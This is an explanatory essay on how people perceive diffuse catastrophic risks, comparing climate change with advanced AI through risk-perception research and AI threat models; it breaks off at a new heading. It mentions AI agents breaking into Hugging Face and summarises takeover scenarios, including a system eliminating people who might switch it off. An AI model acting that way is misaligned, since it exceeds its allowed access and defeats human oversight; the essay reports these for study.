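# Perceiving and communicating diffuse catastrophic risks such as advanced AI

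## What makes a catastrophic risk diffuse

A diffuse risk has causes and harms that are spread over time and space, are hard to observe directly, and lack a single defining event. Climate change is the most studied example. Some philosophers and computer scientists have recently begun to describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in similar terms, as a technology that might do its worst damage through many small changes in many countries over years or decades. Research on how people perceive such risks, and on how experts and governments can communicate them, draws on psychology, sociology, the humanities and the study of disasters. It starts from the puzzle that a danger can grow for decades while scientists measure it and publish the results, and still few people act.

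Disaster management mostly deals with dangers that are not diffuse. *Hazardous event* (2017), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines a hazardous event as a hazard appearing "in a particular place during a particular period of time". UNDRR's wider glossary, *The Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017), distinguishes sudden-onset disasters, such as earthquakes and infrastructure failures, from slow-onset ones, such as drought and sea-level rise. Speed is only one of the ways diffuse risks can differ from other dangers. The table compares a burst dam with climate change and advanced AI on five features.

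| Feature | Dam burst | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Minutes or hours | Decades to centuries | Years of growing ability and use, possibly with a sudden break |
| Location | One valley | Everywhere, unevenly | Wherever firms, states and households rely on AI |
| Visibility | Plain to anyone nearby | Weather is visible; the trend shows up only in measurements | Single products and failures are visible; a shift in who holds influence is much less so |
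| Attributable cause | A wall, its owner, its inspectors | Billions of emitters over generations | Many developers, users and governments, or one system if the failure is abrupt |
| Recognisable moment of disaster | The breach | None that everyone accepts | Perhaps none on a gradual path; an obvious one in a sudden takeover |

These are differences of degree. A dam may burst because of neglect that began thirty years earlier, but the moment it burst is easy to identify.

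Annual warming has risen above and fallen back below 1.5 °C, the limit governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to try to stay under. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *'전례 없는' '극단' '최악' '가중'…기후변화 대응 의지 있나*, gives the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) figures as 1.55 °C above pre-industrial temperatures for 2024 and 1.43 °C for 2025. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts January to September 2026 at about 1.47 °C. On 6 November, the EU's Copernicus climate service judged it virtually certain that the full year would exceed 1.5 °C, according to a news flash, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

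None of those years is enough to show whether the world has passed the limit. Scientists typically judge warming by a 20-year average, as POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, explains, and they date the crossing to the middle of that period. An average of the past two decades therefore describes the climate of about ten years ago. Lab Manager quoted the Met Office scientist Richard Betts as saying that "we would have to wait ten years to confirm" that the world had reached 1.5 °C. A quicker method combines observations from the last decade with model projections for the next, but its answer is still a calculation, not an event that people will remember.

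Harm can be as hard to see as timing. 정 reports two disasters from 2026. In late August, a glacier collapsed in the Himalayas, causing a flash flood that killed more than 1,300 people. In Europe, heat, drought and wildfires caused over 30,000 excess deaths on a preliminary estimate, meaning deaths beyond the number statisticians would expect in ordinary conditions. The European toll is about twenty times larger, but most of those deaths can be detected only by comparing the total with the expected number, whereas the flood had a place, a date and photographs of rescue crews.

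### Threat and attention

Scholars of crisis management call dangers like these creeping crises. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) define a creeping crisis as a threat to a society's values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, is foreshadowed by precursor events, attracts intermittent attention, and meets an inadequate official response. It begins and ends slowly, unlike the Cuban missile crisis, which did both quickly. They describe climate change as reaching people through scattered "small bangs", such as a strangely warm summer, a forest fire in Sweden, or a submerged island in the Indian Ocean.

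Boin and colleagues' account is useful because it treats a threat and the attention it receives as separate variables. AIDS killed Americans for years while politicians kept silent. The Reagan administration began to define it as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985, although his death had not made the disease any more dangerous. Boin and colleagues also describe how authorities who deal competently with an early symptom may let attention lapse while the underlying problem keeps growing.

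*Risk perception* is how people judge and feel about a hazard, as distinct from its measured or modelled size. *Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the things people think about and act on. For someone who agrees that AI might be catastrophic but still votes on rents and hospital queues, perceived risk is high but salience is low. *Framing* means presenting an issue by emphasising one aspect of it. For example, a speaker can present AI as a matter of jobs, children's safety or human extinction.

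### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A lasting worldwide dictatorship would count as such a loss even if most people survived it, and it could develop gradually, with no single day on which it happened.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. A *decisive* catastrophe is one abrupt, overwhelming event. The usual illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips eliminates the people who might switch it off and uses up the world's resources. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". An *accumulative* catastrophe builds up as many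 smaller harms interact and weaken institutions and infrastructure, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this process to the way individually minor greenhouse gas emissions add up to a significant total.

The two routes differ in mechanism as well as speed. A decisive catastrophe starts in one AI system, which can reach every important part of society and grows stronger with each step. An accumulative catastrophe starts in many AI systems at once. Each affects its own cluster of activities, and damage spreads from cluster to cluster. Partial recoveries can occur, but the general trend is downward.

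Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. By then, deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated close to 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has eroded trust. A cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, earlier disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. This route does end in an event, and survivors would probably remember the blackout as the disaster, but they would have far more trouble dating the loss of resilience that made it fatal.

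An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 demonstrated. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but the argument also needs to show that nobody could rebuild afterwards. COVID-19 is an awkward example for that, since economies did reopen.

### The polycrisis model

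A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, applies the idea to AI with three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and the total could cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. He starts from a world where many human institutions hold power, change is slow enough for people to cope with, and no AI system has limitless goals.

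Disinformation and concentrated wealth and power are two of his harms, and his remarks on them fit together into a loop:

1. AI automates work and shifts income from labour to the owners of capital. The gains go mainly to the few countries and people with the best access to the technology.
2. Unemployment and inequality alienate people, and alienation may make them more susceptible to disinformation, which language models can write cheaply and tailor to the reader.
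3. False beliefs and general distrust make it harder for a society to agree on what is wrong, or to carry out a remedy such as an anti-monopoly policy.
4. Wealth and power concentrate further in the absence of that check. The rich can shield themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so the people best placed to act have less reason to.
5. A society that functions worse loses more jobs, alienation deepens, and the loop begins again.

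Bales worries most about feedback loops that weaken only slightly with each cycle. If power becomes extremely concentrated and stays that way, under totalitarian states or monopolies with vast political power, humanity may lose its prospects through a series of steps, none of which was a catastrophe on its own.

The model provides no way to estimate how likely this is. Bales claims only that it is plausible enough to deserve study. He deliberately leaves out the ways AI might help, such as detecting false stories, and he grants that disinformation campaigns had plausibly done little to change election results by early 2025. He also accepts that harms can offset each other, since a dramatic AI accident might prompt regulation that prevents later ones.

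### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state while much seems to be going well, unlike in a polycrisis, where things visibly go wrong.

The argument is that these large systems currently give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will. They do so because people influence them deliberately, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and because they cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both of these influences weaken. Where a system already rewards something bad for people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, because economic power buys political influence and political influence brings more economic power.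 Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

Firms and states have served people partly because they depended on them. Firms have had to please people because people had wages to spend. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments funded by taxes on AI profits might behave like rentier states, which live on revenues such as oil and have less need to heed their citizens. In culture, ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities, but this safeguard would not apply to ideas that AI systems create and pass on among themselves.

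People might not notice that they were losing influence to AI, because GDP would be rising, public services might improve, and elections would continue. Competition would also make the loss hard to stop. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that did not, and countries would face the same pressure from their rivals. Some remedies would create a new problem. If a state paid everyone an income out of AI profits, it would relieve poverty but make citizens dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. All of this could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. The loss is also hard to measure, because researchers lack an outside reference point for how well a whole economy or culture serves people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking figures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but there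 is not yet a measure of human influence comparable to the temperature record for the climate.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have reacted to earlier technologies. This criticism is a little too strong, because Kulveit et al. do discuss strikes, boycotts and protest, and give reasons to expect all of them to lose force. They say much less about when resistance might succeed. Jedlička's underlying point still holds, since people respond to what they believe a technology will do, sometimes before it does anything, much as a sound bank fails once enough depositors expect it to. If he is right, public perception affects how large the AI risk becomes,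 whereas it has no effect on the size of an earthquake.

### Why AI is only partly a diffuse risk

AI may also fail abruptly, and the gradual accounts do not rule out a sudden takeover. Bales, who gives one of these accounts, argues that a society in polycrisis would be easier to seize, because AI systems would already hold much of the power and people would be worse at recognising the danger and coordinating against it. The gradual accounts also differ on whether the process ends in an event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent and no single defining event, yet describes a weakening that goes on "until a critical event triggers a catastrophe".

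AI is therefore only partly a diffuse risk, which limits any comparison with climate change. Findings about how people respond to slow trends, or read charts of them, may apply to gradual disempowerment. They are much less relevant to a takeover that happens within days, which is probably closer to nuclear war. Kasirzadeh would address the decisive risk with central controls like those on nuclear weapons, and the accumulative risk with many separate monitors who share data, as financial regulators do. A warning about "AI risk" that doesn't specify the route can lead people to watch for the wrong thing.

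### Four explanations and where they part

There are four competing explanations for how people and institutions respond to diffuse catastrophic risks. The first is that individual judgement handles them poorly because it evolved and learned on dangers that were near, quick and visible. The second is that people cannot picture these risks as a whole. It draws on Timothy Morton's *hyperobject*, a thing so spread out that people meet only local parts of it, and Rob Nixon's *slow violence*, gradual harm that people seldom see as violence. The third is social filtering, in which media, groups and institutions strengthen or weaken a signal about a risk as they pass it on. The fourth, a sceptical explanation, is that warnings of extinction from AI themselves distort people's view of the risks.

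They disagree on four questions. What does the public already believe about AI catastrophe, and how much does it care compared with other issues? Which messages change minds or behaviour, and do they work by raising fear or *efficacy*, the belief that an action is possible and would reduce the danger? How should communicators present a risk whose probability experts dispute and whose harms may arrive gradually? And do people change their minds after a *warning shot*, an event that does limited harm and that people take as evidence of a much larger danger? Some hoped they would after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

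## How people judge hazards: dread, novelty and control

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident and economic statistics to estimate how much risk a society will tolerate. He assumed that people had found roughly the right balance of risks and benefits by trial and error. On that assumption, he calculated that they tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from a voluntary activity, such as skiing, than from an involuntary hazard with the same benefit, such as food preservatives. Doubts about Starr's assumptions led Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein to ask people directly, as they describe in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* (1986). Their method became known as the psychometric approach. Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, count it as one of the two dominant theories of risk perception, the other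 being based on culture.

### From ratings to a map

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues published their first study in 1978. Their 76 respondents came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon and included members' husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, among them bicycles, smoking, vaccinations and nuclear power, in three steps:

1. One group rated the risk of dying from each item, and another group rated its benefits to society. The lowest item scored 10, and one that seemed twice as risky or beneficial scored 20.
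2. Both groups said whether each risk was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the activity would have to be.
3. Both groups rated each item on seven-point scales for nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether the harm comes at once or later.

The researchers averaged the ratings and ran a factor analysis, a calculation that identifies scales that rise and fall together. Hazards that people rated as voluntary, for instance, usually also scored as controllable and well known, so the nine scales partly repeated one another. Factor analysis replaces them with a few factors, each a weighted mix of the original nine. The first factor is weighted to capture as much of the variation between hazards as possible, and the second to capture as much as possible of what remains. In 1978 two factors captured 80% of the variation. Researchers name factors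 by looking at each quality's *loading*, its correlation with the factor, and these two became known as *unknown risk* and *dread risk*.

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study in 2013 with 75 American adults recruited online. The table gives the loadings from both years. A loading near 1 means that hazards with more of the quality score higher on the factor, a loading near 0 means that the two are unrelated, and a negative loading means that hazards with more of the quality score lower.

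| Quality of the risk | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to the people exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
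| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

People ranked the 30 hazards by risk in much the same order in 1978 and 2013, with a correlation of 0.83. The factors changed more. In 1978 almost every question loaded on the unknown factor, and even the question about dread loaded slightly more on it than on the dread factor. By 2013 control loaded on the dread factor instead. *Perception of risk*, Slovic's 1987 article in *Science*, had already grouped control with dread. In that article, dread risk combines lack of control, catastrophic and fatal effects, a gut feeling of dread, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Unknown risk describes harms that are new, delayed, unobservable, and poorly understood by scientists and the people exposed.

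A hazard's scores on the two factors give it a position on a map. Slovic and his co-authors found that radioactive waste, nuclear reactors and DNA technology scored high on both dread and unknown risk. People thought the risks of microwave ovens and water chlorination were unknown but did not dread them. They dreaded nerve gas and large dams, although they thought those risks were well understood. Bicycles and power mowers scored low on both factors.

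Dread mattered most for what people wanted governments to do. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier laypeople judged it and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce its risk. However, the link between perceived risk and wanting less of it has not replicated well. In 1978 the correlation was 0.75 in one group of respondents and 0.66 in the other, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found only 0.25 and 0.19, neither statistically significant. Their respondents rated handguns the riskiest of all 30 items, yet on average wanted them hardly any safer, whereas those who had rated risks thought cars should be about eight times safer. Such an average can hide disagreement, because people who would allow more risk from guns cancel out people who want much less. Even so, a risk rating alone is not enough to infer how much regulation people want.

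### What death counts leave out

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how laypeople and risk experts rated 30 activities and technologies. The experts' ratings followed annual deaths so closely that the experts seemed to mean little else by "risk", while lay ratings followed deaths only moderately. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, and the experts ranked it 20th. League members ranked X-rays 22nd, and the experts ranked them 7th.

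Laypeople who were asked to estimate annual deaths gave figures somewhat like the technical ones, so ignorance of the death toll does not explain why their ratings of "risk" differed from those of experts. Their ratings differed because they also cared about qualities such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. Slovic and colleagues defend this as legitimate, because anyone who measures risk has to decide which harms count and how much each one weighs, and scientists have no special insight into what society should value. Counting only deaths is also such a decision, since it gives the death of a climber who knowingly took a risk the same weight as the death of a neighbour on whom a company imposed one.

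The defence of lay views works better for values than for facts. In *Rating the Risks*, more than a quarter of respondents expected at least 100,000 deaths from nuclear power if the coming year were disastrous. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with a chance of about one in two million in a given year. Prompt deaths exclude those from later cancers, so the two figures are not fully comparable, but different values cannot explain all of so large a difference. Slovic and colleagues accept that some lay views cannot be defended, and say that people who hold them need better information.

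They also mention that when two other researchers, Earle and Lindell, asked open-ended questions about hazardous industrial sites, nobody brought up future generations, though people express concern for them when a questionnaire has a scale for it. This difference is important for diffuse risks, whose victims may not yet be born, and it should worry anyone who hopes to learn the public's values from these ratings.

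The map helped explain why some small accidents have very large consequences. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody immediately, but it led to stricter regulation, higher construction costs and less use of reactors worldwide. Slovic and his co-authors suspected that people had taken it as a signal that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it. For each of 30 hazards, they asked 78 students how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning of similar or worse ones. The answers correlated 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk, and 0.92 with the two combined. In a smaller study, 21 women judged ten invented accidents. The number of deaths determined how much grief they expected, but how worried they would be and how much effort they wanted to go into prevention depended instead on whether the accident revealed something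 new about the danger.

### Where the factors fail

Nearly all of these results come from ratings averaged across people. These averages explain why people as a group rate nuclear power as riskier than cycling, but they may reveal little about why one person fears nuclear power more than a neighbour does. Slovic and colleagues checked this by reanalysing the answers of 95 laypeople. Across the 30 hazards, average dread correlated 0.68 with average perceived risk. When they compared individuals on one hazard at a time, the correlation averaged only 0.19, and even for nuclear power it was 0.24.

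Part of that fall is an artefact. Careless answers cancel out in an average but not in a single person's ratings, and if everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread cannot explain who fears it more. Gardner and colleagues deliberately recruited people who disagreed, from environmental campaigners to nuclear engineers, and found many of the original relationships among 367 individuals. Even so, a hazard's place on the map is rather little help to a campaigner in predicting which of two people will worry about it.

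The two factors also depend on which hazards the researchers include. In *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (2005), Willis, DeKay and colleagues had 125 laypeople rate 83 ecological hazards and found six factors. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examines Americans' ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. In all four cases, catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences grouped together, as did "unknown to the public" and "unknown to scientists". In two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. Control is therefore the least settled part of the scheme. It grouped with unknown risk in 1978 and with dread in 2013, and it sometimes forms a separate factor. This makes the scheme harder to apply to AI, because loss of control is the central fear in many warnings about it.

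Climate change fits the scheme poorly too. For *Credible Threat*, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) surveyed 3,203 American adults online in April 2020, randomly assigning each of them questions about either climate change or the coronavirus. Respondents found the virus slightly more dreadful, and slightly more threatening to themselves and to humankind. The small difference is surprising, given that governments had by then closed schools and businesses because of the pandemic. People felt about equally well informed about the two, and thought scientists understood climate change better.

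The two threats differed more in how much people felt able to do about them. Respondents thought they could contribute more to stopping the virus than to stopping climate change, and they felt a greater moral responsibility to try. People can stay at home for a month and see case numbers fall, but they cannot see their own household's effect on the climate. They may therefore fear climate change nearly as much as a pandemic and still do less about it. Policy preferences also varied with attention, as respondents who had just answered questions about one threat supported policies against it more than respondents in the other survey did.

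When Bostrom and colleagues ran the traditional factor analysis, the usual two factors did not emerge cleanly. For climate change, the items about how well people and scientists understood the risk joined threat, dread and moral concern in a single factor. This does not refute the two-factor scheme, which came from comparing many hazards, because respondents here judged only one. But it suggests that people do not separate how frightening climate change is from how well they understand it.

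### AI on the map

AI appears to have every quality of a dreaded and unknown hazard. It is new, its developers cannot fully explain how it works, and the gradual harms that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe would take years to appear. People cannot easily opt out when an employer or a government adopts it. The worst outcome that people warn about is the death of everyone. We would therefore expect people to judge AI much as they judge nuclear power, yet they adopted ChatGPT at unprecedented speed after its release in 2022.

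One reason is that "AI" covers many hazards. Nuclear power and X-rays both involve radiation, but the respondents in *Rating the Risks* saw X-rays as more voluntary, more familiar, less catastrophic and less dreadful. A chatbot that drafts a letter is more like an X-ray, because its user chooses it and sees the benefit in seconds, while the dreaded possibilities involve other systems or lie years away. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and organised its analysis by domain and use, from healthcare to security, because people do not hold one attitude to the whole technology.

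Another possible reason is the *affect heuristic*, a mental shortcut that relies on a quick sense, or "affect", that something is good or bad. On this theory, people infer both risks and benefits from that feeling instead of weighing them separately, so a technology they like seems both useful and safe. Anything that makes the technology seem more useful would also make it seem less risky, even if the danger has not changed. In reality, risk and benefit often rise together, because societies have little reason to keep a dangerous technology unless it is useful.

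The evidence for such an inverse link is mixed. Alhakami and Slovic reported it in 1994, but the 1978 study and the 2013 replication found no clear relationship between risk and benefit. In those two studies, different people rated risks and benefits, so one person's liking for a technology could not influence both ratings. In an analysis that Slovic and colleagues cite, some respondents saw beneficial activities as safe, while others readily called an activity both risky and highly beneficial.

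Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence*, applied the founders' method to AI with a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each respondent rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value, so about 230 people rated each statement. The table paraphrases seven of the statements and gives their average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100. Brauner and colleagues published the full ratings in a 2024 preprint.

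| Within ten years, AI ... | Expected | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |
| escapes human control | 18.1 | 57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| approves or refuses major loans | 35.7 | 42.1 | −13.4 | −32.9 |
| makes art that sells | 14.8 | −11.2 | −37.6 | −16.0 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47.0 | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 |
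| helps the respondent with tasks | 39.4 | 2.3 | 29.4 | 17.6 |

Across all 71 statements, the average risk was 34.7, the average benefit −5.2 and the average overall value −19.7, so respondents' view was negative overall. The exceptions were mostly things like help with daily tasks and better health. Help with tasks is what most people get from a chatbot, so someone can use AI every day and still dislike most of what it may become.

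Perceived benefit counted for more than perceived risk in people's overall judgements. In a regression, which separates the two influences, benefit had a weight of +0.672 and risk −0.490, and together they accounted for 96.5% of the variation in overall value. The perceived likelihood of a development made no significant difference. Higher perceived risk went with lower perceived benefit, as the affect heuristic predicts, with a correlation of −0.52 across statements and −0.64 across people. But a correlation doesn't establish that a feeling came first, and people may have noticed that surveillance, for example, is both dangerous and of little use to them.

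The 96.5% is less impressive than it looks because the regression used the averages for the 71 statements, which hide disagreement, as they did in the early studies. The "useful" and "positive" scales also measure nearly the same thing, and their averages correlated at 0.90. Respondents judged each statement quickly, on one scale per quality, and some results are hard to take literally. They rated the destruction of humanity as about as risky as AI deciding on loans, and as less useless than AI making art. *Scope insensitivity*, the tendency for concern to rise far less than the number of victims, may partly explain these ratings. Some people may also have given extinction a low risk rating because they did not believe it would happen, although in general the statements that people thought more likely did not get higher risk ratings.

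Brauner and colleagues also asked respondents what rules on AI should focus on. Human control and supervision came first with 45.3%, far ahead of transparency with 13.0%, even though respondents' everyday judgments of AI followed its usefulness. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) quotes Brauner as saying that developers and policymakers who want more acceptance may achieve more by highlighting tangible benefits than by trying to reduce risks, a finding he calls controversial. If the affect heuristic is at work, highlighting benefits would also make AI seem safer without reducing the actual risks.

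## Why rare events, large numbers and gradual change register weakly

People who fill in a psychometric questionnaire are told which hazards to rate, but in ordinary life they have to notice a hazard first. They will probably notice it late, or not at all, if it is rare, vast or slow. The psychologist Elke Weber, who co-wrote the 2013 replication of the hazard ratings, discussed this problem for climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She argues that people take precautions when they feel worried, and that personal experience produces worry far more reliably than statistics do. In her view, climate scientists worry more than other people partly because they are trained to rely on statistics, and partly because their research takes them to places like the Arctic, where the changes are easy to see.

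### Learning from experience

Suppose a river has a 1% chance of flooding a town in any given year. About 74% of people who have lived beside rivers like this for 30 years will not have seen a flood in that time (0.99^30 ≈ 0.74). People who judge the risk from memory will therefore usually conclude that the river is safe, although the chance of at least one flood in a century is 63%.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested how people choose when they can rely only on memory. They gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, one for each gamble, and each press showed one outcome drawn from that gamble. They could press as often as they liked before deciding which gamble to play for real money.

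In one of the choices, which resembles a decision about insurance, students could take a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32 points, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across all six choices, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the differences were consistent with the idea that people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

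Part of the explanation is that rare events often show up less than their probability implies in small samples. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per choice, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% outcome, about 392 of them will see that outcome once or never, and 323 will see it three times or more. Weber adds that people give recent events more weight than older ones. People therefore usually give a rare event too little weight, because it probably hasn't happened recently, but give it too much for a while after it happens.

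Some psychologists have replied that the gap is mostly sampling error, since a student who never draws the rare outcome doesn't know about it and so can't be underweighting it. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. The dispute matters little for disaster planning. Thirty years without a flood are also a sampling error, and a family that skips insurance because of them is as exposed as one that knows about the risk and underweights it.

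The experiment used only mild risks, which matters more. Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a probability of 20% or less as rare, the rarest outcome had a probability of 2.5%, and the largest possible loss was 64 cents. Floods also differ from worldwide disasters because they can hit one town and spare another. If a thousand towns each face their own 1% annual risk, some will have flooded within 30 years, and their residents can warn the others. Nobody can ever have experience of human extinction. Even if people could survive a worldwide disaster, one with a 1% annual risk would have a 74% chance of not happening in 30 years, so there might be nobody who had seen it.

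People also draw on events they know only from the news, history or films. *Availability* is the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this and other biases to global risks in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008). He describes how dams and levees can stop small floods, so that people remember fewer floods and build on the flood plain, and the rare flood that gets past the defences does far more damage. He suspects that societies with good protection against minor hazards neglect major ones for the same reason.

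The same research also gives a reason to expect too much worry. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose under risk, people tend to give a small probability too much weight when they read it instead of learning it from experience. Weber gives the example of a childhood vaccine. Some parents refuse it after reading that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the injection, while doctors remember thousands of injections after which nothing happened. Many people are in both positions with AI. Like the doctors, they have used chatbots many times without disaster, and like the parents, they have read that experts give some chance of catastrophe. We can't learn from choices between gambles which of the two will count for more. Weber also notes that people sometimes ignore a small stated risk, as when they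 turn down subsidised flood insurance.

### Large numbers

Scope insensitivity would make the size of a catastrophe as hard to register as its probability. In the best-known demonstration, economists asked shoppers at two American malls how much more their households would pay each year, through higher prices, for nets to keep migrating birds out of ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The average for 200,000 birds was a tenth higher than for 2,000, a difference that was not statistically significant.

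The shoppers had some reason to treat the three numbers alike, because the questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million birds on that migration route. The shares were much less than 1%, less than 1%, and about 2%, so anyone who went by the percentages would have seen a small problem in every version.

Surveys like this, known as contingent valuation, put a price on things that nobody sells, including the damage from oil spills. Exxon sponsored research that criticised them. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, defends the method. He blames insensitive answers on poor surveys, with vague descriptions or promises that respondents doubt anyone will keep. He reviews more than 30 tests with separate groups of respondents and argues that insensitivity is not the typical result. He also rechecked Kahneman's famous claim that people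 in Toronto would pay "only slightly" more to protect all the lakes in Ontario than those in one small area. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found that they would pay 50% more.

An extra 50% shows that people noticed the difference, but it is still not much for a whole province. William Desvousges, who had led the bird survey, later made a similar point about the tests in general. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (2012), he, Mathews and Train observed that the standard test checks only whether people offer significantly more for more of a good, not whether they offer enough more. They found only three studies in which anyone could judge that. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that Desvousges and his co-authors had misread their study when they called its effect too small. Carson holds that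 the theory predicts only the direction of the difference, and a tenth clean lake may indeed be worth less to someone than the first, but this defence is much weaker when the good is human lives.

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, hold that "a life is a life", however many other people are in danger. They compare how people perceive deaths with how they perceive light, where each extra lamp seems to add less brightness than the one before. In an earlier experiment they cite, the perceived size of a war grew with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32, so a war with ten times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. But when the experimenters gave the same totals as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, making perceived size almost proportional to the number of deaths.

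Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues then ran three studies of their own:

1. They asked 54 students about two programmes that would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. About 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference, and 14% preferred the larger one.
2. They asked 162 students whether to send a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The students chose to send it to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time.
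3. They asked 165 students how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. Most required more lives if the disease was more common. Among those students, the median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000.

The numbing was much weaker when students could compare their options directly. In a second part of the third study, they saw three treatments side by side with the number of lives each would save, and more than 60% ranked them by that number. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tried to repeat the first two studies in *Numbing or sensitization?*. According to FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, three attempts at the first study failed and showed the opposite effect, and the overall outcome was mixed. People can respond to the number of lives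 at stake, but whether they do seems to depend a good deal on how it is presented.

### Is extinction a special case?

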